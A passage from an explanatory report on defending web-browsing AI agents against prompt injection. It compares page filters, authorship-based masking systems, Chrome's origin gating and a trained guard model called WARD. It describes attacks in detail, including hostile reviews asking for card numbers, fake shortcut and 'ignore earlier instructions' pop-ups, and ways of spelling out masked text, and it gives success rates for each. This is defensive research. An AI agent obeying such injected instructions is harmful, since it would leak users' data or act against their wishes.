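In another defence in the experiment, a separate model looked for attacks and ended the task whenever it found one. Attack success fell to zero, but so did task success, because every task in the attack conditions contained an attack. On clean pages, false alarms reduced GPT-4.1's task success from 51.8% to 46.5%. Stopping is a reasonable response to an attempt to get Alice's card number, but anyone who can post a comment could exploit this defence to keep agents away from a shop.

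### When the filter is unsure

A filter also needs a policy for lines whose relevance is unclear. Kerboua and colleagues compared three. They instructed the small model to keep doubtful lines in the soft version, which they adopted for FocusAgent, and to remove them in the aggressive version. The neutral version gave no instruction for doubtful lines. Without attacks, the agent completed 52.6% of the forum tasks with the soft filter, 47.8% with the aggressive one and 39.5% with the neutral one.

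Oddly, the neutral filter did worst, although it removed 59% of the text and the aggressive one removed 64%. The researchers conclude that the small model needs explicit instructions on how to handle uncertainty. The results have standard errors of 4.7 points, so the gap between the soft and aggressive filters could be due to chance, though this is less likely for the gap between soft and neutral. On WorkArena, the agent completed 49.7% of its tasks with the aggressive filter, which removed 71% of the text, and 51.5% with the soft filter. The amount of text a filter removes is evidently a poor guide to how much it reduces task completion.

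None of the three versions was tested under attack with the others held constant. Keeping doubtful lines raises the chance of keeping a hostile one, so the best policy for ordinary pages may not be the best for dangerous ones.

### What the filter hid by mistake

Out of 330 WorkArena tasks, the agent failed 15 with the filter that it had completed with the whole page when it ran on GPT-4.1, and 18 when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In more than half of these failures, the agent got stuck repeating the same few actions until it ran out of steps.

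One task was to order an iPad mini. The filter kept the product listing but removed a "Preview" button that opened the choices of colour and storage. The agent scrolled up and down looking for them, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats. When agents had the whole page, they usually got out of such situations in three to nine steps. The request didn't mention a preview, so the button didn't look relevant until the agent needed it.

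Charts caused a different problem for Claude. Their values were in the text descriptions of images, which the filter tended to discard in favour of menus and links. Claude read the answer and finished in one step when it had the whole page, but with the filtered page it decided the answer must be somewhere else and spent all 15 steps looking through the wrong pages. This is more worrying than getting stuck, because the agent took a line's absence from its input as evidence that the page didn't contain it.

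Simpler filters had more trouble of this kind. The researchers tested some that chose passages by their similarity to the request and the agent's earlier actions, using either shared keywords or a numerical measure of meaning. With short passages, agents using these filters completed between 42.4% and 45.8% of WorkArena tasks, compared with 53.6% when they had the whole page. The researchers attribute this gap to the many things a task depends on that aren't in the request. An agent that estimates q from the request's wording alone will therefore set it too low.

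A less drastic approach is to keep a trace of each removed element. In one version, the agent could still see whether a removed line was a button, a list or a section, and the identifier needed to click on it, but not its text. The agent completed 53.9% of its WorkArena tasks this way, about the same as when it saw the whole page. The researchers preferred full removal because the traces took up so much room that the filter no longer saved money. That saving hardly matters for security, and an agent that knows a button exists can look for a safe way to find out what it does.

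### Losses that don't show up as failed tasks

Benchmarks such as WorkArena and WebArena measure whether the agent finished the task, so they can detect that it missed a button it needed, but not that it incurred an unwanted charge. An agent that buys Alice the right bow counts as successful even if it overlooked information that would have changed her mind. It could miss fees, recalls, consent choices and fraud warnings without lowering its score. How often filtering causes such losses is unknown, but it is possible to say where they are likely.

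Fees are the most ordinary case. A shop may show a delivery surcharge in small text beside the total or behind a link for more details. Alice asked for a bow, so a filter that looks for bows may drop the line about the surcharge. Even without a filter, agents in the *SusBench* experiment rarely opened the link to a hidden fee. Fees are common at checkout, so q is high there and skipping is hard to justify.

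Recall notices are very rare but very valuable to read, which makes them almost impossible to test for. If one page in 100,000 carries such a notice, a benchmark of a few hundred tasks will probably contain none, and an agent that skips every notice will score as well as one that reads them. Developers who tune a filter on ordinary tasks will therefore tend to conclude that the regions where these notices appear are worthless.

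Consent choices are different because leaving one unread can mean accepting the default the site has set. If a box agreeing to marketing emails is already ticked, an agent that doesn't notice it accepts the emails on Alice's behalf. A subscription that renews by default works the same way. The agent therefore can't treat skipping these choices as the cautious option.

Fraud warnings are probably the hardest case for a filter. Suppose a marketplace banner says that several buyers have reported a seller and that Alice should not pay by bank transfer. Like most of the attacks in these experiments, the banner is urgent, interrupts the task and tells the reader to do something else. A filter instructed to remove suspicious text may remove it. If it does, the agent goes on to read and trust the seller's own description without the warning that would have made it careful.

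These losses occur mostly around payment, sign-up and the sharing of personal data. An agent could read more of the page at those points than it does while browsing. But L is also highest there, so it makes sense to combine the extra reading with tighter limits on what the agent can do before Alice approves.

### How people tune out security warnings

People's response to security warnings is a cautionary example of skipping messages that look familiar. After seeing enough warnings, people pay less attention to each one, even without deciding that they are useless. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something repeated.

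Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used brain scans to measure how quickly people habituate to warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, combines brain scans with a longer experiment on people's own phones, because scans alone can't show whether people ignore real warnings. In the first part, participants saw 260 warnings a day for five days while the researchers recorded brain activity and eye movements. Attention declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight.

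In the second part, students installed and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks, from an app store built by the researchers. Each app displayed a list of the permissions it requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and tested them on these rules before they started. The 102 students who took part on at least half of the days saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of them risky.

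Students who saw the same warning every time accepted more of the risky apps as the weeks went by, even though they knew exactly what to look for. Students whose warnings changed colour, layout or animation also became less careful, but much more slowly. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university, says that people heeded the changing warnings 20 percent more of the time. The students had been asked to install apps every day and were paid to keep going, so they had some reason to click through, as do most people who see a warning in the middle of a task.

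Habituation to one message can spread to others. Vance and colleagues review an experiment on browser warnings about insecure connections from *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009). Participants remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. The review also covers a study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change at once. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

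People don't ignore every security warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* analyzed more than 25 million real warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. So users turned back at most of these warnings, though the figures don't show whether they read them or just backed away from an alarming screen.

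A deployed model usually doesn't change as it reads pages, so it won't learn to ignore warnings over a working week. It could still learn to do so if its developers trained it on thousands of pop-ups that were nearly all irrelevant. The human results suggest that it would first miss the rare message that looks like all the others but has different content.

### Should the agent say what it left unread?

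An agent that skips part of a page may have read less of it than its user thinks. If it reports to Alice that the bow costs $180 with no other charges, she will assume that it looked for other charges. FocusAgent's placeholders show the larger model how many lines are missing, but Alice doesn't see them because she sees only the result.

Telling Alice about everything the agent skipped would soon become useless. Villa and Tan report an average of 23 pieces of outside content on a page where people carry out tasks, so an agent that skipped them all on five pages would send her more than 100 notices while buying one bow. The experiments on habituation suggest that she would quickly stop reading the notices, and might also pay less attention when the agent asked her to approve the payment.

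It would be better for the agent to disclose unread regions when they bear on what it claims or is about to do. An agent that hasn't read the delivery terms shouldn't say there are no extra charges. It should read them or say it didn't check. Before a payment or another step that is hard to undo, it could mention any unread region that might affect the decision, such as a message from the shop that appeared at checkout. A full list could stay in a log for Alice to open if something goes wrong.

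The agent can't know for certain which unread regions might affect the decision. But the software that removed a region can often report its size, position, when it appeared and sometimes who supplied it. Alice can do more with "The shop opened a pop-up when I pressed Pay, and I didn't read it" than with a count of missing lines. A separate model that can't take actions could also answer limited questions about the hidden text.

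Telling Alice about the unread region has a drawback, because she may go and read it herself. If it contains instructions for AI models, they will probably just look strange to her. If it contains a convincing scam aimed at people, the agent has exposed her to the risk it avoided. The message should therefore describe the region without repeating its text or linking to anything in it.

Even with selective disclosure, Alice would probably never see the recall notice in the ad slot, because the software would classify it as an advertisement and put it in the log. The agent would protect her better by checking for recalls directly before buying anything that could hurt her.

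## Hiding regions according to who wrote them

FocusAgent's filter has to read a line before it can decide whether the task needs it. Software can instead hide a region based on who wrote it, which it can often determine from the page's structure before any model reads the text. Two systems published in July 2026 do this: Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), described in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), and Prismata (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Both aim to treat the purchase button in Alice's shop as the shop's and Eve's review as a stranger's, wherever they appear on the screen.

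### Placeholders and typed questions

UCM treats content as untrusted if the site's owner can't vouch for it, including reviews, comments, and listings that the owner collects from outside sellers. In the main version, the owner marks these elements in the page's code. When the page loads, a script hides each marked element and shows a placeholder instead, such as "review:3". It does the same for marked elements that appear later. The agent works from screenshots, so it sees the site's usual menus, buttons and layout, with placeholders where the untrusted content would be.

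If the agent needs information from a hidden element, it asks a second model, which the researchers call the quarantined model. The agent names the element, writes a question and chooses the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or one option from a list. It has to set a range for any number, and a list can have at most ten options. The quarantined model reads the element, reasons about it and answers. Software discards the reasoning and passes the answer to the agent only if it fits the requested type.

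Suppose Alice's agent asks how favourable Eve's review is, from 1 to 5. Even if Eve's text takes over the quarantined model completely, the model can return only a number from 1 to 5, so Eve cannot use it to pass the agent an instruction to post Alice's card details. Nikolić and colleagues take the restricted types from earlier work by Jacob and colleagues, which fixed one type for each piece of data in advance. In UCM, the agent chooses the question and the type as it works.

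The agent can query each element only five times per task, and its instructions forbid it from using lists of options to spell out hidden text. Without these limits, it could rebuild Eve's sentence one letter at a time and then obey it.

### Working with a masked page

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum and a job board, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks needed only the site's own content, such as filtering products by size. The other half needed something from a hidden element, such as the number of votes on a forum post. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it on both kinds of task. Masking raised the typical cost of a task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter. For example,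 an agent might use the site's filter instead of scrolling when a long list is masked.

These pages contained no attacks, and the researchers had labelled every element themselves, so the results show how much masking hinders agents under good conditions. A harder test used GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The researchers labelled its pages by hand and tried 41 kinds of task from WebArena. The agents still completed most of them, but failed those that needed free text from a hidden element. For example, they couldn't name a project's three most active contributors or give a contributor's email address.

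For these cases, UCM has a fallback that lets the quarantined model return text if the agent declares a task unsolvable and the user approves the text first. The user sees the agent's question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can edit or reject the answer. With this fallback, the agents did as well as they had without masking. But security then depends on the user reading each answer carefully, and someone who has approved ten harmless names in a row may not do so for the eleventh.

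The attack test used WASP, an existing set of attacks on GitLab with 12 goals, such as deleting a project. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them by giving the agent a task that required it to read a hostile problem report closely, giving the reports plausible titles and having another model rewrite attacks that failed. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 17% of the attacks with no defence, 8% with a warning in its instructions and none with UCM.

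With only 12 goals, the difference between 17% and 8% is about one attack. UCM's design is a better reason to expect no successful attacks, because the hostile sentence never reaches the agent. That protection depends on every untrusted element being labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled the hostile description as trusted, 6% of the attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a warning alone.

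### Labelling a page without reading its text

Few owners label their pages for agents today. Nikolić and colleagues found that only 15 to 30 rules were enough to label a site by hand, but someone still has to write them, so they tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could. A model that read the page to find the untrusted parts would be exposed to the attacks inside them, so the researchers first replaced each passage of text with a note of its length and removed identifying details from links and image names.

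This left a skeleton of nested elements and the names developers had given them. A name such as "featured-review" indicates that a customer's words belong there, even with the text removed. The model also received a short description of the site, and the researchers asked it over three rounds to look for anything it had missed. They compared the result with their own labels on three sites.

| Site | Correctly masked | Masked by mistake (false positives) | Left visible by mistake (false negatives) | F1 |
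|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

The percentages are shares of all the kinds of element that either the researchers or the model marked as untrusted. A false positive hides some of the site's own content, so the agent may miss a button it needs. A false negative leaves a stranger's text where it can attack the agent. The F1 score combines the two into one number, with 1 as a perfect score:

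F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + false positives + false negatives)

F1 weights the two errors equally, so it is a poor measure of security. On GitLab, the model missed about one in ten kinds of element that the researchers had marked as untrusted, and the test with the mislabelled description shows that a single miss can let attacks through. On Booking.com it missed about 7%, although many names in that site's code are meaningless strings such as "ss133neaa". Because the scores count kinds of element, one miss could expose the agent to a single box or to every comment on the page.

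### Judging an element by what surrounds it

Prismata also works without labels from the owner. Eve wrote the words of her review, but the shop's developers wrote the elements around them, such as the review card and the list headed "Reviews". Villa and colleagues use these outer elements, known as ancestors, to decide how far to trust what is inside. Each time the agent receives a page, Prismata does the following:

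1. A model sees only Alice's request and decides whose content the task needs. For the best-reviewed bow, it should keep content from users and can drop advertisements.
2. For each button, link and form field, a model sees the request and the chain of elements from the top of the page down to that control. It decides whether the task calls for the control. "Add to cart" should pass, and the reply box under a review should not.
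3. A model works down the page tree and labels each element by author, seeing only that element and its ancestors. When it meets a sign such as the heading "Reviews", everything inside gets the same label unread. Nothing can receive more trust than the element that contains it.
4. Ordinary code removes what the task doesn't need, makes the remaining outside content read-only, and rejects any attempt to click or type where the labels forbid it.

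If the task needs reviews, Prismata lets the agent read Eve's full review, whereas UCM would hide it. The agent might try to follow Eve's instruction, but it couldn't post Alice's card number in the reply box because the box is disabled.

The labels are least reliable when a stranger's text lies on the chain leading to a control. For example, a button for sending messages might sit inside a profile box that also contains a display name. Villa and colleagues measured how often this happens in their survey of web pages. They say in their introduction that the survey covered more than 1,500 sites, but in describing their method they list 2,832 domains for half of the pages alone. Of the 90,408 pieces of outside content, 1,086 (1.2%) contained a control. In all but 94 of these, a sign such as a heading came first, so Prismata could have applied the label before reading the stranger's text.

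Of those 94 controls, 79 were ordinary links. Villa and colleagues excluded them, which leaves 15 cases, or 0.017%. They did so because following a link on a well-built site shouldn't change anything, and because links to other sites fall outside the problem they set out to solve. The second reason is less reassuring, since many attackers want to get the agent onto another site.

The main attack test used three kinds of pop-up on WebArena, including the fake shortcut described earlier.

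| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Task success without Prismata | Task success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False "task completed" message | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

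When there was no attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. Prismata also raised the cost of running a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even with software that reused labels from similar pages.

Pop-ups are an easy case for hiding because none of these tasks needed anything in them. Text that the agent has to read is a harder case, and there is little evidence about it. Villa and colleagues also ran the original WASP attacks, but only one attempt succeeded in each set of runs without Prismata, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

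To check the labels, an expert spent about 20 hours labelling 20 pages by hand. With each of six labelling models, at least 93% of the elements that Prismata left available to the agent were also available under the expert's labels. GPT-5.4-nano, the strictest model, reached almost 99% but withheld 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed.

### Content that outside scripts write

Many sites load scripts from other companies for advertising, payments or measuring traffic. Such a script can write a button into the site's own page instead of a separate frame, and the browser records the button as the site's. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, argues that this undermines both UCM and Prismata. The site's owner can't label a button in advance without knowing what the script will write, and a model may find nothing around the button to show that another company's script wrote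 it.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element as the page loads. On 1,270 homepages captured in September 2026, an average of 10% of a page's elements came from third parties according to the browser's own records, and 22.7% according to INTACT. Across all the pages, the browser's records missed 58.7% of the third-party elements, including 90.3% of those that accept typed text. INTACT overcounts somewhat because some companies serve their own files from a second domain, as the holiday rental site Vrbo does with travel-assets.com.

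INTACT then has a model pick the part of the page where the task can best be done and go through it one element at a time. For each element, the model sees the user's request, that element and a short log of the actions chosen so far, with no text from any other element. Software ties each action to the element the model was looking at. If an advertiser's note tells the agent to open a rival's offer, the model reading the note can act only on the note, and plain text has nothing to click. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on anything from a third party.

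To test the worst case, Iqbal instructed the model to obey any injected instruction, even against the user's wishes, and added one attack to each of 1,091 pages. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each of these could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Of these 140 attacks, 132 directed the agent to the attacker's own element, usually a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. Only 8 of the 545 attacks that pointed to something else on the page got through.

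A user who approves requests without reading them would lose this protection, but the requests should be rare. Of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, 112 would have produced one, and 58 of those involved a cookie or privacy notice.

Reading one element at a time is slow. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner, and Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds. The model also can't compare two prices, because it never reads them together. A judge model rated 56.2% of INTACT's plans suitable and 10% unsuitable, compared with 59.3% and 4.9% for the ordinary planner. It rated the remaining plans uncertain. The test didn't carry out any of the plans, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would have finished.

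INTACT's rule for authorship also has a large gap for Alice. It treats everything the site's own server delivers as trusted, including Eve's review on the shop's site. INTACT would still keep the review from directing a click elsewhere on the page, but it wouldn't ask for consent before following a link inside the review. Its record of scripts is most useful for advertisements and embedded services, which labels are also most likely to miss.

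### What Chrome hides from its agent

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a coarser design that Google has published for its own browser. Chrome sorts content by origin, roughly the web address that supplied it. For each task, a gating function with no access to untrusted page content decides which origins are relevant. The agent may only read from some of these origins, but may also click and type on others. Chrome hides embedded frames from all other origins from the model. Google's illustration shows a page with banner ads as a person would see it, and the same page with the ads hidden from the agent. This is similar to banner blindness, except that Chrome identifies the ads by their origin rather than their appearance.

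The first version tracked only the origins on which the agent may act. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for an attack in which a hostile page or frame uses the agent to steal content from another origin. The attack would still need a successful prompt injection, and they carried it out in full only on OpenAI's Atlas. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described Chrome's agent as limited to origins relevant to the task, but didn't mention hiding frames.

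Even the full design would leave Eve's review visible, because the review has the same origin as the purchase button. A button that an outside script writes into the page also has the shop's origin. Chrome relies on other safeguards for these cases. A separate model receives a description of each proposed action, but not the page, and compares the action with the user's goal. The agent is also supposed to ask the user before buying anything or sending a message.

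Google has also begun asking site owners for labels. WebMCP is an experimental way for a website to offer agents tools, such as a product search. Google (2026) asks owners to add an "untrustedContentHint" to any tool that returns content from users or outside sources. The label covers a tool's output rather than a region of a page, and Google says WebMCP may still change, but it is a real example of the labelling that UCM needs. UCM masks untrusted content, whereas Google, in its example instructions for agents, tells the model to read WebMCP output for context and never to follow commands found in it.

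### When the owner is the attacker

UCM, Prismata and INTACT are all designed for sites whose owners are honest. Nikolić and colleagues assume that owners put nothing hostile in the regions they control. They point out that half of all web traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations, and suggest using UCM with a list of trusted sites. Villa and colleagues set out to protect people on harmless sites where someone other than the owner has posted an attack. Iqbal trusts the site's server and the site's own scripts.

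This assumption isn't stated in Chrome's design, and Parker lists malicious sites among the places where injections appear. But hiding unrelated origins can't help when the task requires the hostile site. Chrome then relies on its scan of each page for injections, its checks on actions and the user's confirmation.

Site operators placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, so a system that trusts owners would not hide them. Few of these injections were meant to steal anything, though, and injections were less common on popular sites. Trusting the owner is reasonable when Alice names a well-known shop, but much less so when her agent picks an unfamiliar one from search results. On a site like the fake ALDI shop described earlier, criminals own every region, so labels based on authorship would mark their invented trust seals as trusted.

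### False answers and fake reviews

Even if the owner is honest and every label is correct, strangers still have some influence. In UCM, Eve can't send the agent an instruction, but she can make the quarantined model give a false answer. UCM limits the damage by querying the model about each review separately. If the bow has ten reviews, changing one answer from 1 to 5 raises the average by 0.4. To shift the average further, she has to post more reviews, as she would to mislead human shoppers.

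A false answer is more dangerous when the agent has to pick one hidden item from several. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a GitLab user who asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it has a quarantined model check them one at a time and acts on the first "yes". If an attacker's project comes first and its name tricks the model into answering "yes", the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. The researchers found this by simulating an attacker who could choose every answer, which is harder to do with only a project name. They suggest checking all the candidates at once and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering.

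Prismata isn't designed to stop Eve from praising a rival bow. Alice's task requires the agent to read reviews and buy a bow, so buying the wrong one is within the agent's permissions.

Even the shop's own regions can contain strangers' claims. Nikolić and colleagues tell their labelling model to trust scores that the site calculates, such as an average rating. A score can't contain an instruction, but it depends on customers' votes, so labelling it correctly as the shop's doesn't guarantee that it's accurate.

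The recall notice in the ad slot raises the opposite problem, because it is true but the agent never sees it. Prismata would delete the notice if the task didn't seem to need advertisements. UCM would replace it with a placeholder, and the agent would have little reason to ask what was behind it. But typed questions make it easy to ask anyway. Before buying, the agent could ask whether each hidden ad mentions a safety recall of this bow, and check any "yes" with the maker. A false "yes" would waste one check, and a false "no" would leave Alice no worse off than if the agent had skipped the ad. Nobody has tested this routine yet.

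### Screen position and page structure

UCM and Prismata also rely on a layout prior, since both set expectations for a region before the agent reads it. They use the region's place in the page's structure as evidence of who wrote it. In banner blindness, people have learned to use a region's look and its place on the screen as evidence of whether it is useful.

People can ignore the trusted parts of a page and read the untrusted ones. On a Booking.com search page, the labelling model marked the hotels' names, descriptions and photographs as untrusted, but not the site's menus and search controls. A person looking for a room reads the hotel listings and ignores most of the rest of the page. An agent that copied this habit would concentrate on the part that outsiders had written.

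Labels based on page structure also survive visual changes that confuse people. When Owens and colleagues moved the side ads to the left, people looked there first because they expected a menu. To UCM, an ad that moves to the left is still the same element with the same label. Making an ad resemble the rest of the site, like the disguised ads in *SusBench*, doesn't change who supplied it either, so a disguise alone isn't enough to avoid masking. How attackers respond to masking is a separate question.

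The four designs differ in how good their evidence of authorship is, and in what they do with it:

| Design | Evidence of authorship | Eve's review | Ad that an outside script writes into the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | The owner's labels, or a model's guess from the page's skeleton | Hidden, but the agent can ask typed questions | Hidden if labelled |
| Prismata | A model's judgement of the surrounding elements | Read-only if the task needs reviews | Removed or read-only if its surroundings give it away |
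| INTACT | A record of the script that wrote each element | Counts as the shop's, but can't direct clicks elsewhere | The agent needs consent to act on it |
| Chrome | The origin of the page or frame | Visible | Visible |

The case for copying people assumes that attacks are concentrated in regions an agent can recognise without reading them. Screen position identifies only some advertisements. Page structure can also identify reviews and comments, at least on sites whose code is informative. Reviews are more useful than most ads, so an agent would lose more if they were hidden and it couldn't ask questions about them.

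### Where appearance could still help

All four designs need access to the browser's internal records. UCM's agent sees only screenshots, but software uses the DOM to mask the page first. An agent that controls a remote desktop, or reads a page that the site draws as one large picture, has no DOM tree for the content it sees. Before reading anything, it can judge regions only by their position and appearance, so a visual prior learned from many pages could be valuable.

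A visual prior could also help on unlabelled pages where it is hard to tell from the code who wrote what. A border, a grey background or the word "Sponsored" may mark a boundary that isn't visible in a skeleton without text. Prismata also doesn't handle images, since it covers only text.

When the agent has both kinds of evidence, it would be safest to let a region's appearance lower its trust but never raise it. If the code suggests that a region is the shop's but it looks like an advertisement, the agent can treat it as a stranger's. If the code identifies an advertiser but the region looks like the shop's, the agent should rely on the code, because an advertiser can copy the shop's colours far more easily than it can change the record of who supplied the ad. In UCM's test with the mislabelled description, an agent that checked appearance might have noticed that the text looked like a user's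 post.

Such a rule would also produce false alarms. Benway's banners looked like advertising but held the site's own links, so an agent following the rule would have hidden them. With UCM's typed questions, the agent could still have asked whether a banner led to the item it was looking for.

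## Training a model to expect trouble in certain regions

In UCM and Prismata, expectations about a region come from labels and rules outside the agent. An agent could also learn a layout prior through training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score better on a set of examples. Developers could train the agent on recordings of where people look, examples of planted instructions to disregard, or rewards for finishing tasks without harm. They could also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate guard model to spot attacks.

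### Copying where people look

The most literal way to give an agent banner blindness would be to record people's eye movements on many web pages and train a model to predict where people look and for how long. The agent could then read the regions predicted to get the most attention and skip the rest.

No published web agent from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been trained on human gaze, although a project filed under eye tracking or interface design would be easy to miss. Developers do train agents on recordings of human actions. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) lists several collections of human demonstrations, including 715,000 episodes on Android devices and about 2,000 web tasks. It also lists software-generated collections, such as 94,000 recordings made by exploring 49,000 web addresses. *A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) describes four approaches, none of which needs gaze data: prompting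 a model without training it, teaching it to understand interfaces, fine-tuning it on particular tasks, and rewarding it for what it does on live pages.

Recordings of human clicks show some banner blindness, because people rarely click on ads. A model trained to imitate these clicks learns that the next click is seldom on an ad, but not whether the person read the ad before clicking elsewhere.

Gaze data would fill that gap but would teach the model little about security. Someone comparing bows spends a long time on the reviews, so the model would learn to read Eve's review closely. The recording would look much the same whether the person believed Eve or thought she was a crank. The model would also copy people's oversights, so if they missed answers in side ads, it would probably miss many of the same answers.

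### Teaching a model to treat page text as data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example here contains a user's request, a page with a planted instruction, and the response a well-behaved agent would give, which the model is trained to produce.

Two projects from 2024 set the pattern for training models to resist planted instructions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that a tool such as a browser returns. The training examples include conflicts between these ranks, and the model learns to follow the higher one. SecAlign, from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, takes an input that contains a planted instruction and pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second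 less likely.

Knowing that an ad has no authority over them seems to protect people who read advertisements, and both methods aim to give a model the same protection. But the instruction hierarchy ranks text by the channel it arrives through, and a whole shop page arrives through one channel, so the shop's request to choose a size and Eve's request for a card number have the same rank. To tell them apart, the model has to judge what each request is for, or the page text needs labels showing who wrote each part.

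The model can also learn the wrong rule from the examples. If the correct response always ignores the instructions on the page, the agent may stop following legitimate ones, such as the steps of a checkout. If the planted instruction always comes at the end of the page, the model may learn only to distrust the last paragraph.

OpenAI's tests still use ranks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect attack as one hidden in material from a tool. In August 2026, the GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to write attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two tests used different attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but attacks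 in web pages are clearly the harder kind to resist.

### Rewarding finished tasks and penalising harm

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task rather than supplying the correct response. Anthropic trains Claude partly this way, by placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model when it recognises them and refuses to comply.

A reward for refusing attacks is not enough by itself, because an agent that does nothing would earn it every time. The score also has to include the user's task. A simple version would be:

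reward = S − λ × H

S is 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 if it didn't. H is 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The developer chooses λ, the number of finished tasks that one successful attack cancels out.

Suppose half of the training pages have an attack in an ad slot, and an agent that reads the slot obeys one attack in ten. Suppose also that useful information in the slot lets the agent finish two more tasks in every hundred. With λ set to 1, reading the slot gains 0.02 and loses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent scores better by skipping it. Training would then push the agent towards something like banner blindness. If the agent obeyed only one attack in a hundred, the loss would fall to 0.005 and the agent would score better by reading the slot.

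Reinforcement learning would probably produce banner blindness mainly in models that can't learn to recognise attacks. The habit could also persist after a model improves, because an agent that always skips the ad slot never learns that it can now read it safely.

The model also learns to overestimate how common attacks are, because developers have to put them on many training pages or it would hardly ever encounter one. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. At that rate, even the agent that obeys one attack in ten should read the slot, but it would have learned whether to read it from pages where half the slots were hostile.

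### WARD, a guard trained on hostile and harmless text

A guard model reads the same page as the agent and raises an alarm if it finds an attack. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a small guard model they trained on 177,585 examples. They argue that fine-tuning the agent itself has given limited protection and can make it worse at its ordinary work.

To make the examples, the researchers had a browsing agent visit hundreds of popular websites and save the code and a screenshot of each page. They then inserted text into the saved pages as pop-ups, banners, badges, alert boxes, notifications, chat windows and footers. They also built imitation shops, social networks, and email and messaging services, where they put text into posts, comments, messages and product descriptions. An attack could appear in the page's code, the screenshot or both.

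For each page, the researchers chose a place for the text and had a model write two versions. One was meant to achieve an attacker's goal, such as extracting personal information, and the other was harmless and suited the page. Because both kinds of text appeared in the same places, the guard had to learn something about the text to do well and couldn't just treat every pop-up as an attack.

The guard learns to give a verdict, the attacker's goal, an explanation, and the attack's source (code, screenshot or both). It doesn't learn to name the region or its author. In a final stage, Cao and colleagues trained the guard with reinforcement learning against a model that kept rewriting its attacks. The guard earned 1 point for the right verdict and source, half a point for the right verdict alone, and nothing for a wrong verdict.

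The smaller of two versions of WARD caught 99.6% of attacks on websites outside its training data. It also caught every attack in four collections by other researchers, including one based on the pop-ups from Zhang, Yu and Yang's experiment. GPT-5.4, a far larger general-purpose model, caught 92.1% of the attacks in WARD's own test and did nearly as well as WARD on the pop-ups. The other collections are better evidence because WARD's own test came from the same process as its training data, which gives WARD an advantage.

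Cao and colleagues also tested the guard alongside two working agents, using a set of attacks on imitation shopping, news, email and messaging sites. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Defence | Computer-use agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Browser Use (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 77.0% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 33.0% | 75.0% |
| WARD | 0% | 0% |

The guard runs while the agent is choosing its action. It takes about 2.4 seconds per page, less than any of the agents it was timed against, so it adds no delay. It doesn't cover pixel attacks like WebInject.

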